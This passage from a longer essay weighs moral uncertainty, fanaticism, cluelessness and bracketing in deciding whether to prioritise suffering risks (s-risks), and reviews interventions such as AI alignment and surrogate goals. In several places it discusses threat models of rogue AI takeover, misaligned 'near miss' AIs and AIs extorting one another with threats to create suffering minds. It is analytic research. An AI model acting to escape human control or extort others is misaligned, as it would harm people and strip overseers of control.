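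Following the most likely theory also makes the decision depend on how we count theories. Suppose someone is 90% confident that some finite exchange rate is correct, but splits that confidence equally among ten possible rates, and gives the other 10% to a lexical view. Each rate gets only 9%, so this person would have to follow the lexical view.

The best-known rule that weighs the stakes is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports an option. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. We choose the option with the highest total. This treats moral theories the way an expected-value calculation treats possible facts, but it works only if choiceworthiness is measured in the same units across theories.

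### Matching the units

Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a k of 1 and 10% to a k of 1,000. If a unit of happiness is worth 1 on both views, a unit of suffering has an expected weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, so this person should act as if k were about 101.

We could instead give a unit of suffering a weight of 1 on both views. A unit of happiness is then worth 1 on the first view and 0.001 on the second, so its expected value is 0.9001. Dividing 1 by 0.9001 gives an effective k of about 1.1.

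| What has the same size on both views | Effective k | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | 101 | −0.010 | 0.807 |
| A unit of suffering | 1.11 | 0.0096 | 0.0089 |
| The gap between the good and bad futures | 1.22 | 0.0096 | 0.0098 |
| The gap between a future ten times as good and the bad one | 2.21 | 0.0094 | 0.0177 |

Survival work is harmful and s-risk work is extremely valuable if happiness is the common unit, but survival work comes first if suffering is the unit. The person's credences and the facts about the projects are the same in both cases.

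We can't tell from the two views which unit to use. If we multiply all of a theory's values by a thousand, its ranking of options stays the same, so we can't infer the theory's true scale from that ranking. Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* gives a similar example about Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of a painful cancer at 23. If we give equal credence to a traditional and a negative utilitarian view, Jim's life is bad on balance if the two views agree about the value of his happiness, but good if they agree about the badness of his suffering.

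When we are uncertain only about facts, we can average the possibilities using a fixed unit. For example, if we know how much pleasure a human feels but think two elephants together might feel half or twice as much, we can use the human's pleasure as the unit. We have no such unit when we are unsure how much pleasure and pain matter.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe several ways to match theories, including one that relies on the theories' content. For example, the total view and the view that only present people matter can agree about the value of helping someone alive today, which gives them a common unit. But views with different exchange rates between happiness and suffering agree both about how amounts of happiness compare with each other and about how amounts of suffering do. These two areas of agreement lead to the first two rows of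 the table.

Another method uses only the structure of the theories, for instance by scaling them so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same on each. In the third row, this puts Project B very slightly ahead. The last row adds a possible future ten times as good as the good one, which nearly doubles the effective k even though neither project affects the chance of that future.

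A person might also be free to choose any of a wide range of standards. Under moral uncertainty, some of these standards would then favour s-risk work and others would favour survival work.

### How the total view can dominate

Some theories can prevail over others whichever method we use to match them. Suppose we can slightly raise the wellbeing of everyone alive by accepting a small extra risk of extinction. On the average view and on variable-value views, the benefit of taking the risk stays below some limit, however many future people there are. On the total view, the expected loss from the extra risk keeps growing with the number of future people. Greaves and Ord show that avoiding the risk is the better choice if the future population is large enough, given any credence above zero in the total view and any fixed way of matching the theories.

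Judging by their illustrative figures, this could happen in practice. They assume that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion new people each century. They then suppose that everyone alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If helping a present person is worth the same on both views, the net benefit on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only present people. The sacrifice is then worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the other view. For settling 100,000 planets, the corresponding ratio is a hundred million.

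A theory can avoid being outweighed in this way only if its case against survival also grows without limit as the future population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory they left out meets this condition. But strong negative utilitarianism meets it if extinction leaves nothing that can suffer and a fixed share of future lives contains suffering. So does any additive view whose k is above the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering. A larger future raises the stakes on these views as fast as on the total view, so the result again depends on how we match the theories' units.

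Critical-level views aren't outweighed either. A small credence in one can reverse the total view's conclusion about an s-risk. If someone has four times as much credence in the total view as in a critical-level view, the two together are equivalent to one view with a fifth of that critical level. For example, 99% credence in the total view and 1% in a critical level of +1 gives an effective level of +0.01. The 10^30 digital minds at +0.01 then add no value, so the 10^25 tormented ones make their civilisation bad overall.

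As with any critical level, though, enough lives just above it can outweigh torment or be better than any population of excellent lives. Greaves and Ord accept that this could be a reason to reject maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least in extreme cases.

### Whether lexical views dominate in turn

If someone has even 1% credence that torment is infinitely bad compared with lesser harms and goods, that credence seems to determine every choice that affects the chance of torment. Project A slightly raises that chance, so it would be unacceptable no matter how many happy people it might lead to.

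This conclusion also depends on matching the views so that happiness has the same finite value on the lexical view as on the others. If torment instead has the same finite badness on every view, happiness has no measurable value on the lexical view. Having 1% credence in that view then raises the effective k only from 1 to about 1.01, so survival work would still come first.

A lexical view can also favour survival. Someone might give 1% credence to the view that a flourishing civilisation is infinitely good, so that no amount of suffering could outweigh it. With infinite values on both sides, an expected-value calculation may give no answer.

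Greaves and Ord distinguish two kinds of case with low probabilities and high stakes. Insuring a house against an unlikely fire is sensible, but handing your wallet to a mugger who claims secret powers and promises an enormous reward doesn't seem to be, however large the reward. They think the total view's dominance is usually more like the insurance case, because a careful person should probably give that view at least 1% credence. A lexical view might deserve as much credence, but its infinite stakes resemble the mugger's promise.

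### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed handling moral uncertainty without putting all theories on one scale. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what to do. Bostrom described this as a metaphor rather than an exact theory.

Newberry and Ord suggest a voting method in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 90 delegates favour a k of 1, 10 favour a k of 1,000, and they don't bargain, Project A has a 90% chance of winning and Project B has a 10% chance. The smaller group can't force its choice on the larger one, but its 10% chance of winning means the larger group has to take it into account.

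Bargaining lets delegates show which decisions matter most to them. Suppose the parliament must also award a second grant, either to a project that creates 0.02 units of happiness or to one that prevents 0.00005 units of suffering. The majority prefers the project that creates happiness, while the minority, which counts the suffering as 0.05, prefers the one that prevents suffering. The minority offers all its votes on this grant in return for 50 votes for Project B.

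Measured by each group's own standards, the majority loses 0.0008 in expected value on the choice between A and B but gains about 0.002 on the second grant. The minority gains about 4.1 on that choice and loses 0.003 on the second grant. Both groups benefit, and Project B's chance of winning rises to 60%. Each group compares only its own gains and losses, so nobody needs to know how to convert one group's scale into the other's.

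If delegates for a lexical view held 1% of the seats, they couldn't decide every vote. But they would trade almost anything else for votes on preventing torment, so they might have more than 1% of the influence over s-risk work.

Reducing Suffering prefers this approach to calculating a single average, and suggests the factions could divide resources among their favourite projects. The parliament would then support some s-risk work but not necessarily make it the top priority. The outcome also depends on what the parliament votes on, how the delegates bargain and which voting method they use, much of which Newberry and Ord leave open. In this example, the minority would have had much less to offer without the second grant.

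### Surviving first and reflecting later

Another response to moral uncertainty is to keep our options open. If humanity survives, our descendants can think about ethics for much longer than we have, discover which priorities are right and act on them. DiGiovanni reports the argument that we should therefore prevent extinction first, even if s-risks look more important by our present standards, because the possible gains from later discoveries would outweigh the harm of neglecting s-risks for now.

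DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, human values often no longer determine what happens. An AI that permanently disempowered humans could create astronomical suffering, and humans who later decided this was wrong couldn't stop it. People might also settle distant star systems before they had thought carefully about ethics. The distances between their civilisations would then make it hard to coordinate on preventing suffering, even if most of them later agreed that it was important.

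In the example with Projects A and B, a surviving future had a 2% chance of being bad. Suppose that people remain in control in half of these bad futures, and that reflection would lead them to turn those futures into good ones. Then the chance of a bad future falls to 1%, and survival work is harmful only if k is above 99, rather than above 49. But if people have lost control in all the bad futures, reflection doesn't change the calculation.

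The value of keeping options open supports work on human survival only if the survivors are likely to reflect and still be able to act on what they learn. It also supports preventing an irreversible s-risk, which, like extinction, would end humanity's chance to correct its mistakes.

### Whether the theories agree in practice

We might not need a rule for moral uncertainty if the main theories recommend the same actions. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the theories partly agree when a large enough population exists whatever we do. The average view and variable-value views then rank our options much as a critical-level view does, with the critical level equal to the average wellbeing of that background population.

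They calculate how much the background population could matter for preventing an existential catastrophe. They assume that ten billion people are alive at +1, that 10^17 future people would live at +2, that the background population has an average wellbeing of zero, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. With no background population, the average view makes it worth giving up about 0.000002 units of wellbeing per living person to reduce that chance by one in a million. This rises to 0.004 units with a background population of 10^13, and to about 20 units with one of 10^20. Twenty units is far more than each person has, and almost exactly the figure on the matching critical-level view.

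For the same reason, the size of an s-risk can matter greatly on the average view, as in the earlier example with 10^40 alien lives. Some egalitarian views even end up giving suffering extra weight. One that Tarsney and Thomas discuss starts with total wellbeing and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the average gap in wellbeing between people, multiplied by the size of the population and by a number, α, that sets how much inequality matters. If a vast background population has a wellbeing of exactly zero, each added unit of happiness counts as 1 − 2α, and each added unit of suffering counts as 1 + 2α. The exchange rate, k, is then 3 if α is 0.25. Even if α is only 0.05, k is about 1.22, which is just enough to put Project B ahead of Project A.

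But even when the average view agrees with a critical-level view, it can disagree with the total view. Suppose the background population consists mostly of wild animals with an average wellbeing of −0.1, and a civilisation spreads similar animals to a thousand planets. Their average wellbeing is also −0.1, so the overall average doesn't change. On the average view, this does no harm, but on the total view it adds an astronomical amount of suffering.

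In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) look for agreement on a more immediate problem, climate change. They suggest that investing in young women's education in developing countries could be good on both the total and average views. Some women would choose to have fewer children, so fewer good lives would exist this century. But average wellbeing would rise, and a safer climate could allow enough extra good lives later to more than make up the difference.

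They also give a case in which all plausible axiologies agree. If some future lives would contain only terrible suffering, and preventing them would also reduce harmful emissions, then we should prevent them, provided nothing else is relevant. The same applies to an s-risk project that stops an AI from creating minds in torment and has no other important effects.

Arrhenius and colleagues point to non-human animals as a possible exception to the agreement between views in population ethics about policy. Natural selection may keep a wild species' average wellbeing within a narrow range, so that a change in conditions mainly affects how many animals there are. The total and average views could then recommend very different policies. Spreading wildlife through space would raise this problem on a much larger scale.

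Agreement about which option is best may also not be enough to guide a decision when money or influence is limited. A politician who has to compromise needs to know how much worse 95% decarbonisation is than 100%, and the theories may disagree about that even if they all favour 100%. A foundation dividing its money between survival and s-risk work has the same difficulty, since it can accept that both are good and still not know how much to give to each.

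Arrhenius and colleagues also suggest restricting the principles of population ethics to populations that our policies could affect. They prove that a theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion and satisfy restricted versions of the other five conditions in Arrhenius's impossibility theorem. It can do this by following the total view up to some maximum population and limiting the value of extra lives beyond it. But one maximum they consider is 10^58 lives. The digital civilisation has about 10^30, so such a theory would still rank that civilisation, with its 10^25 minds in torment, above the small, peaceful future.

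## Low probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Even if a foundation had settled every question about value, it would still need to know how much of the expected suffering lies in the very worst futures and whether its own work would make those futures less likely.

### How much suffering lies in the worst futures

The case for prioritising s-risks relies partly on a worst-case focus. Baumann compares three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with astronomical suffering. The premise is that the third is the most important to prevent, even though it is less likely. Someone who rejected this premise completely would work towards a future free of suffering instead.

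Baumann thinks it is hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to cancel out the difference in scale. The worst future only has to be plausible and much worse than the present suffering of wild animals, and it need not involve leaving Earth. People may also undervalue work on s-risks because helping 10 out of 10 victims feels more worthwhile than helping 10 out of 100. This known bias makes reducing suffering from 10 units to zero seem to achieve more than reducing it from 100 to 90.

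A model with three futures leaves out everything in between. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with a million units of suffering and a 10% chance of one with 100,000. Each adds 10,000 units to the expected total, so looking only at the worst future would miss half of it. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann asks how unevenly expected suffering is spread over all possible futures. Worst cases would dominate if, for example, the worst 1% of futures accounted for more than half of it. Another test uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a tiny share of futures contains nearly all of it. Baumann suggests a threshold of 0.75, compared with a coefficient of between 0.61 and 0.68 for global income.

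Baumann finds it plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Multiplying these factors gives a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are moderate and a few are enormous. The parameter σ measures how spread out the outcomes are.

| σ | Suffering one standard deviation above the median, compared with the median | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
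|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.97 | 75% |

Nobody knows the real value of σ. If it is 2, the distribution passes the Gini test, but the worst 1% of futures accounts for well under half of expected suffering.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether to focus on worst cases. Deaths in wars seem to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve, so it is plausible to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. But people rarely prepare for an earthquake that would kill half the population, and police forces spend a large part of their budgets on the worst crimes without ignoring the others. Factory farming may not be by far the largest source of human-caused suffering today if we also count industrial fishing and insect farming. Baumann recommends spending a significant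 share of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

The result also depends on what we count as a separate future. If the universe might be far larger than we think, the futures with the most suffering could be those in which it is, which nobody can influence. Baumann therefore compares the states that civilisation might eventually settle into, and estimates the suffering in each by averaging over open questions such as the size of the universe. It is unclear whether these averages would differ by more than a factor of a million. Some of the worst states may also be bad because suffering in them is hard to prevent, which would be a reason to work on milder ones.

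### Many routes to an s-risk

Many unlikely routes to an s-risk can add up to a non-negligible probability. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes these routes as many ways to lose. For example, with 100 independent routes at 0.1% each, the probability of at least one occurring would be about 9.5%.

But with so many routes, blocking any one of them is less useful. Halving the chance of one route would lower the total by less than 0.05 percentage points. If a single cause accounted for the whole 9.5%, halving its chance would lower the total by almost five points. The number of routes is therefore a better reason to worry about s-risks in general than to try to prevent one particular scenario.

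The same problem affects the argument from fat tails. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out that a fat tail does not imply that one source of suffering, or even a few, will account for most of the expected total. The worst 1% of futures could contain most of the expected suffering and still be bad for many different reasons. Someone who accepts that worst cases dominate may therefore prefer broad strategies that help in many of them, including cases nobody has thought of. Baumann credits this point to Vinding.

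### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Even if some s-risk is fairly likely, the chance that one foundation's money prevents it may be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

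Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it lets a large enough payoff make up for any low probability, however close to zero. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Giving suffering extra weight makes this problem more pressing for s-risk work. If a unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of happiness, a chance of preventing torment can be a thousand times smaller than under equal weighting and still take priority over the same certain gain in happiness.

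The main defence of fanaticism is that the alternatives seem even worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose work Greaves and MacAskill describe, consider a sequence of options that starts with saving a thousand lives for certain. Suppose each later option is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before but would save ten times as many lives. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this final gamble is better than saving the thousand. To avoid this conclusion, a theory must hold that at some step no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a 1% drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid. They show that timid theories also imply extreme caution in some cases and can make a choice depend on distant events that it does not affect.

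This argument has the same structure as the sequence argument against lexical views, so anyone who accepts a sharp threshold between kinds of suffering may also accept one between probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case for longtermism could fail, and note that research on theories that avoid it has barely begun.

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the relevant probabilities are small enough to make acting on them fanatical. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. An individual donor's chance is much smaller. If the chance is proportional to the money, a $10,000 gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making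 the difference, and few everyday precautions address a risk that small.

This reply works less well for s-risks, because DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than extinction. If an s-risk were a thousand times less likely than the AI catastrophe but just as easy to prevent, spending $1 billion would have a one-in-100-million chance of averting it. A foundation that ignored all chances below one in a million would fund work against the AI catastrophe but not against the s-risk.

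Such a foundation would also have to decide whether to apply its threshold to each scenario or to a project as a whole. Suppose a broad project had a one-in-ten-million chance of averting each of a thousand separate scenarios. Each of those chances would fall below the threshold, but the project's overall chance of averting at least one scenario would be about one in 10,000.

### Effects that cancel out and effects that do not

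The calculations so far assume that a project makes bad futures at least slightly less likely. Cluelessness is the inability to tell whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one and considers only the simple form harmless.

Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly delays other people on their way home. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child does is then a consequence of the help. Such effects are much larger than the benefit to the lady, and they are unlikely to actually cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will on average be about 80 units from zero. We therefore have no idea whether helping her will turn out for the best.

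Helping someone could lead to the birth of a dictator, but it is equally plausible that not helping would. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit.

This reasoning treats possibilities as equally probable when we have no more reason to expect one than another. Many philosophers reject that principle because its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. A book of unknown colour has a 50% chance of being red if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a much smaller chance if we list every colour. Greaves thinks some restricted version of the principle must be right, and that it applies to the case of the old lady because the stories match so exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

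In complex cases, there are reasons to expect each option to have systematically better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and the effects of that change could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, but they are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

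Work meant to reduce s-risks could also increase them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that human civilisation might cause suffering itself, but might also affect how much suffering alien civilisations cause. A project that made human expansion less likely would lower the chance that humans spread suffering, but also the chance that they reduce suffering caused by others. The essay tentatively concludes that the safest course for many value systems is to focus on improving the quality of humanity's future.

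### Using a range of probabilities

Greaves explores the idea that someone facing complex cluelessness should have a set of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Suppose a project would prevent 100 units of suffering if it worked and cause 100 if it backfired, and the evidence is compatible with any chance of backfiring between 10% and 60%. The expected benefit could then be anything from +80 to −20.

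This is different from a tie. If the options were tied, adding a guaranteed benefit of 5 units to the project would make it the better option. Here it only moves the range to between +85 and −15, so we still can't say whether the project does more good than harm.

There is no agreed rule for choosing in such cases. On a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so the foundation may fund the project or not. On a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better under any of them, so both funding the project and refusing would be wrong. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical view that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it, in which case there is nothing special about cluelessness.

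### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In 2025, DiGiovanni argued for a more radical conclusion based on unawareness, which means not having thought of some relevant possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering what science could achieve. Even the possibilities we have thought of are vague. For example, "rogue AI takes over" covers futures full of contented minds, full of misery, or with no minds at all.

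DiGiovanni's method starts with a list of the kinds of future we can think of, plus a catch-all category for everything else. We divide each kind into rough versions and give each version a value. We then consider every probability distribution over these versions that we can't reasonably rule out, and calculate each strategy's expected value under each one. One strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. If neither strategy is better and their expected values aren't equal under every distribution, we can't rank them.

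DiGiovanni thinks the set of distributions should be very wide. If we discover a new way for a project to backfire, we should probably revise our estimate of how much else we have missed, but it is unclear by how much. The possibilities we know of may also be a biased sample, since we tend to notice those that interest us or our friends. More detailed categories would not solve the problem, because ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, each of which needs a probability and a value.

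In DiGiovanni's worked example, an AI safety project changes the chances of four kinds of future. All the numbers are rough guesses. On the example's scale, a future controlled by rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1, while one controlled by benevolent humans could be worth anything from 0.2 to 2. DiGiovanni calculates the project's value by multiplying the change in each future's probability by that future's value, then adding the four results.

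| Future and its value | Change in probability | Contribution if the benevolent future is worth 2.0 | Contribution if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI (0.7) | −0.020 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans (2.0 or 0.2) | +0.010 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans (−0.2) | +0.001 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else (0) | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both columns, the project works as intended and makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely. But if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, it is worse than the AI's future, and the project does harm. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might be less cooperative than AIs, or might reflect less before fixing their values permanently. The project breaks even if the benevolent future is worth 1.42, which is well within the range of guesses.

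DiGiovanni objects to taking the middle of the range, 1.1, and concluding that the project does slight harm, because nothing in the evidence favours that number over the others. On this view, impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason either to carry out the project or to refrain from it. Other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would still apply.

The difficulty would remain even if we settled on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. In the earlier example, Project B lowered the chance of a bad future by one percentage point if humanity survived, and was worth 0.008k, where k is the exchange rate. If the project might instead raise that chance by a tenth of a point, its value could range from −0.0008k to 0.008k. A higher k increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so we can't use it to determine which to expect.

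### Good targets and reliable methods

DiGiovanni's short essay *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) separates two requirements for a project to be good despite our deep uncertainty. A project is outcome-robust if changing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It is implementation-robust if it would change the target in that direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

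The AI safety project in the table fails the test of outcome robustness because preventing an AI takeover may not be an improvement. DiGiovanni's other guesses about the project include failures of implementation. In one pair of guesses, the project is worth +0.0005 if it makes a takeover half a percentage point less likely, but −0.0045 if it makes a takeover half a point more likely, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

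In another pair, the project makes a takeover 0.2 points less likely either way. If all of that probability goes to the benevolent future, the project is worth +0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to other bad futures instead, perhaps because the project made a war between great powers more likely, the project is worth −0.0003.

Reducing severe suffering makes the outcome better on almost any moral view, as long as nothing else changes. But no project acts directly on the total amount of suffering in the universe. Projects change things such as who controls powerful AI or how far civilisation spreads, and the effect on the total can be very uncertain, for example because aliens might also cause suffering.

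### Lasting states and the size of the uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the worry that our influence on the far future will fade or become unpredictable. They define a persistent state as one that the world would be expected to remain in for an extremely long time after entering it. Suppose the world may soon enter one of several such states, some much better than others, and we can change the odds of entering each. We then don't need to forecast the next million years, because the effects of our choice will last.

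Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Another is a civilisation ruled by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and watch for any threat to its rule. This answer applies well to s-risks, because many of the worst scenarios involve a permanent loss of control.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) reply that we need to know both which lasting states are good and whether our actions make them more likely, and the causal routes from present actions to such states are complicated. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. DiGiovanni's example also assumes that the world will soon settle into a lasting state, yet the project's value can still be positive or negative.

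Greaves and MacAskill accept that such estimates are uncertain but deny that they are uncertain enough to undermine longtermism. They cautiously estimate that there is at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Even with only 10^14 future lives at stake, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives.

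The figure for AI would fall to 0.001 lives per $100 only if the chance of catastrophe and the share of that risk that $1 billion would prevent were both 0.001%. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set of probabilities includes such a pessimistic view, though they admit this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt it as a single best estimate. They also see unawareness as much like ordinary ignorance, and think we can include a catch-all category for what we have missed and do the best we can with the information we have.

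Kollin and colleagues consider this confidence unjustified. Greaves and MacAskill rule out an estimate of very small benefit, whereas DiGiovanni's guesses include harm. Greaves and MacAskill do say it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to be counterproductive as to succeed. But even if they are right, the expected effect could be negative, because the possible harms could be larger than the benefits.

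Someone could also reply that if people have looked hard for ways a project might backfire and found only far-fetched ones, there are probably few serious ones. This is reasonable if many people have studied the project from different points of view. It is less reassuring in a field where people keep finding important new considerations, and where the people looking have similar interests and read the same things.

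Another option is to pay for research, or to save the money until somebody knows how to use it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that if these count as options, we can influence the far future if something we could do now would make a significant difference to its expected value, or if research would eventually reveal something that would. DiGiovanni answers that saving and research have side effects too. Money saved might have paid for something urgent, for example, and we have no better way of weighing that loss against the possible gain.

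### Setting aside what we cannot assess

If our effects on the far future are impossible to assess but too important to ignore, we can't even say that giving out bednets is better than granting wishes to sick children. Kollin and colleagues want to keep the common-sense view that we should set aside ("bracket") such effects and decide based on the rest.

In their example, a donation to the malaria charity gives one child 10 units of welfare, and a donation to the wish charity gives another child 1 unit. Future generations have a welfare of −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish donation but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria donation, which might increase the population.

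The wish donation has an expected total of 1 + 5, or 6 units. The malaria donation's expected total ranges from −60 to 15 depending on the probabilities, so neither donation is always better. If we leave out future generations, the malaria donation is better, by 10 units to 1.

There are two ways to turn this into a general rule. In bottom-up bracketing, we leave out each person for whom we can't say which option is better, and add up the results for the rest. In top-down bracketing, we find the largest groups for which we can say which option is better in total, and prefer an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. Both rules favour the malaria donation.

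Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara will receive one of two treatments, and we have no idea how likely rain is.

| Treatment and weather | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| X, no rain | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Y, rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Y, no rain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

We can't say which treatment is better for Ben or for Cara, so the bottom-up rule counts only the effect on Ann and recommends X. But we can compare the totals for all three people, and Y's is higher whatever the weather, so the top-down rule recommends Y. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a reply to their paper, defends the bottom-up rule and argues that their reason for rejecting it is poorly motivated.

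Both rules can also rank options in a circle. Suppose Ann gets 2 units of welfare from option P, 1 from Q and 0 from R. If it rains, Ben gets 2 from P, 20 from Q and 10 from R. If it stays dry, he gets 10 from P, 2 from Q and 20 from R. We can't say whether P or Q is better for Ben, so we go by Ann's welfare and choose P. For the same reason, we choose Q over R. But R is better for Ben than P in any weather, by more than Ann would lose, so we choose R over P.

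Someone with such preferences could end up worse off after a series of trades. Kollin and colleagues answer that we should first rule out any plan that involves choosing something clearly worse overall at some point, then use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. This prevents the losing trades, although they are not sure it is the best version of the rule. It may fail to recommend gathering information that would make an effect possible to assess.

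To use bracketing, we must also decide how to divide up the effects. Our actions change who will be born, so many future people would exist under only one option, and it is unclear what it means for an option to be better for them. Kollin and colleagues suggest that we could compare regions of space and time instead of people. This avoids the question of identity, but dividing the effects differently could change the recommendation.

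Sylvester Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work over longtermism, because we can usually say more about what is good for beings in the near future. Some of the strongest doubts about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation devoted to reducing s-risks. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé work there, and Kollin did part of the research there.

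If AI might soon kill many people who are alive today, AI safety could remain important even if we ignore everything that would happen afterwards. Work on s-risks is harder to defend this way, since nearly all the victims would live in the far future. If we can't say whether a project would help those victims, bracketing leaves them out, and we have to compare the project with near-term work such as bednets by its effects on people and animals in the near future.

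## What s-risk reducers propose and how it could backfire

People try to reduce s-risks by working on their possible causes. DiGiovanni distinguishes targeted projects, such as research on how AI systems respond to threats, from broad ones, such as promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering. Targeted projects change fewer things, so they can go wrong in fewer ways, but broad ones may help in futures nobody has foreseen.

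### Aligning AI with human intentions

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, mainly targets incidental s-risks. An AI indifferent to suffering would create miserable workers or simulations whenever they were useful, but people who controlled their AI could forbid this.

DiGiovanni considers alignment neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. People who control an aligned AI may not care about digital minds, or may be cruel. An AI that escapes human control would not necessarily cause astronomical suffering, especially if its developers have at least kept it from becoming spiteful.

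Partly successful research could make things worse by producing a near miss instead of an indifferent AI. Suppose that, without further research, there is a 60% chance of an indifferent AI, a 35% chance of an aligned one and a 5% chance of a near miss, and that research would change these figures to 50%, 43% and 7%. Suppose also that an indifferent AI would cause 1 unit of suffering and an aligned one half a unit. The research would then increase expected suffering if a near miss would cause more than 3 units. As discussed earlier, a near miss could be far worse than that or milder than an indifferent AI, depending on the error.

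AI companies will try to align their systems regardless of what s-risk reducers do, so one more researcher may have only a small effect in either direction. That researcher could still choose projects that make near misses less likely, such as checks for reversed goals.

Most moral views support alignment because a misaligned AI might kill everyone alive today. The total view also counts the happy lives that an aligned AI could make possible, which may outweigh a small added risk of a near miss. Someone who counts only suffering has to estimate how bad near misses would be.

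### Redirecting threats at something harmless

In the extortion scenario described earlier, one AI demands resources from another and threatens to create suffering minds if the target refuses. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the target adopts so that the extorter will aim threats at something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

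In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob, who would otherwise threaten to kill her unless she pays him, can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a useless sphere and she stays alive.

The table applies this to the two AIs, using invented numbers. Each pair lists the target's payoff first, measured by the values the target had before adopting the surrogate goal.

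| What happens | Threat to create suffering minds | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives up the resources | −10, +10 | −10, +10 |
| Target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −1,000, −20 | 0, −19 |

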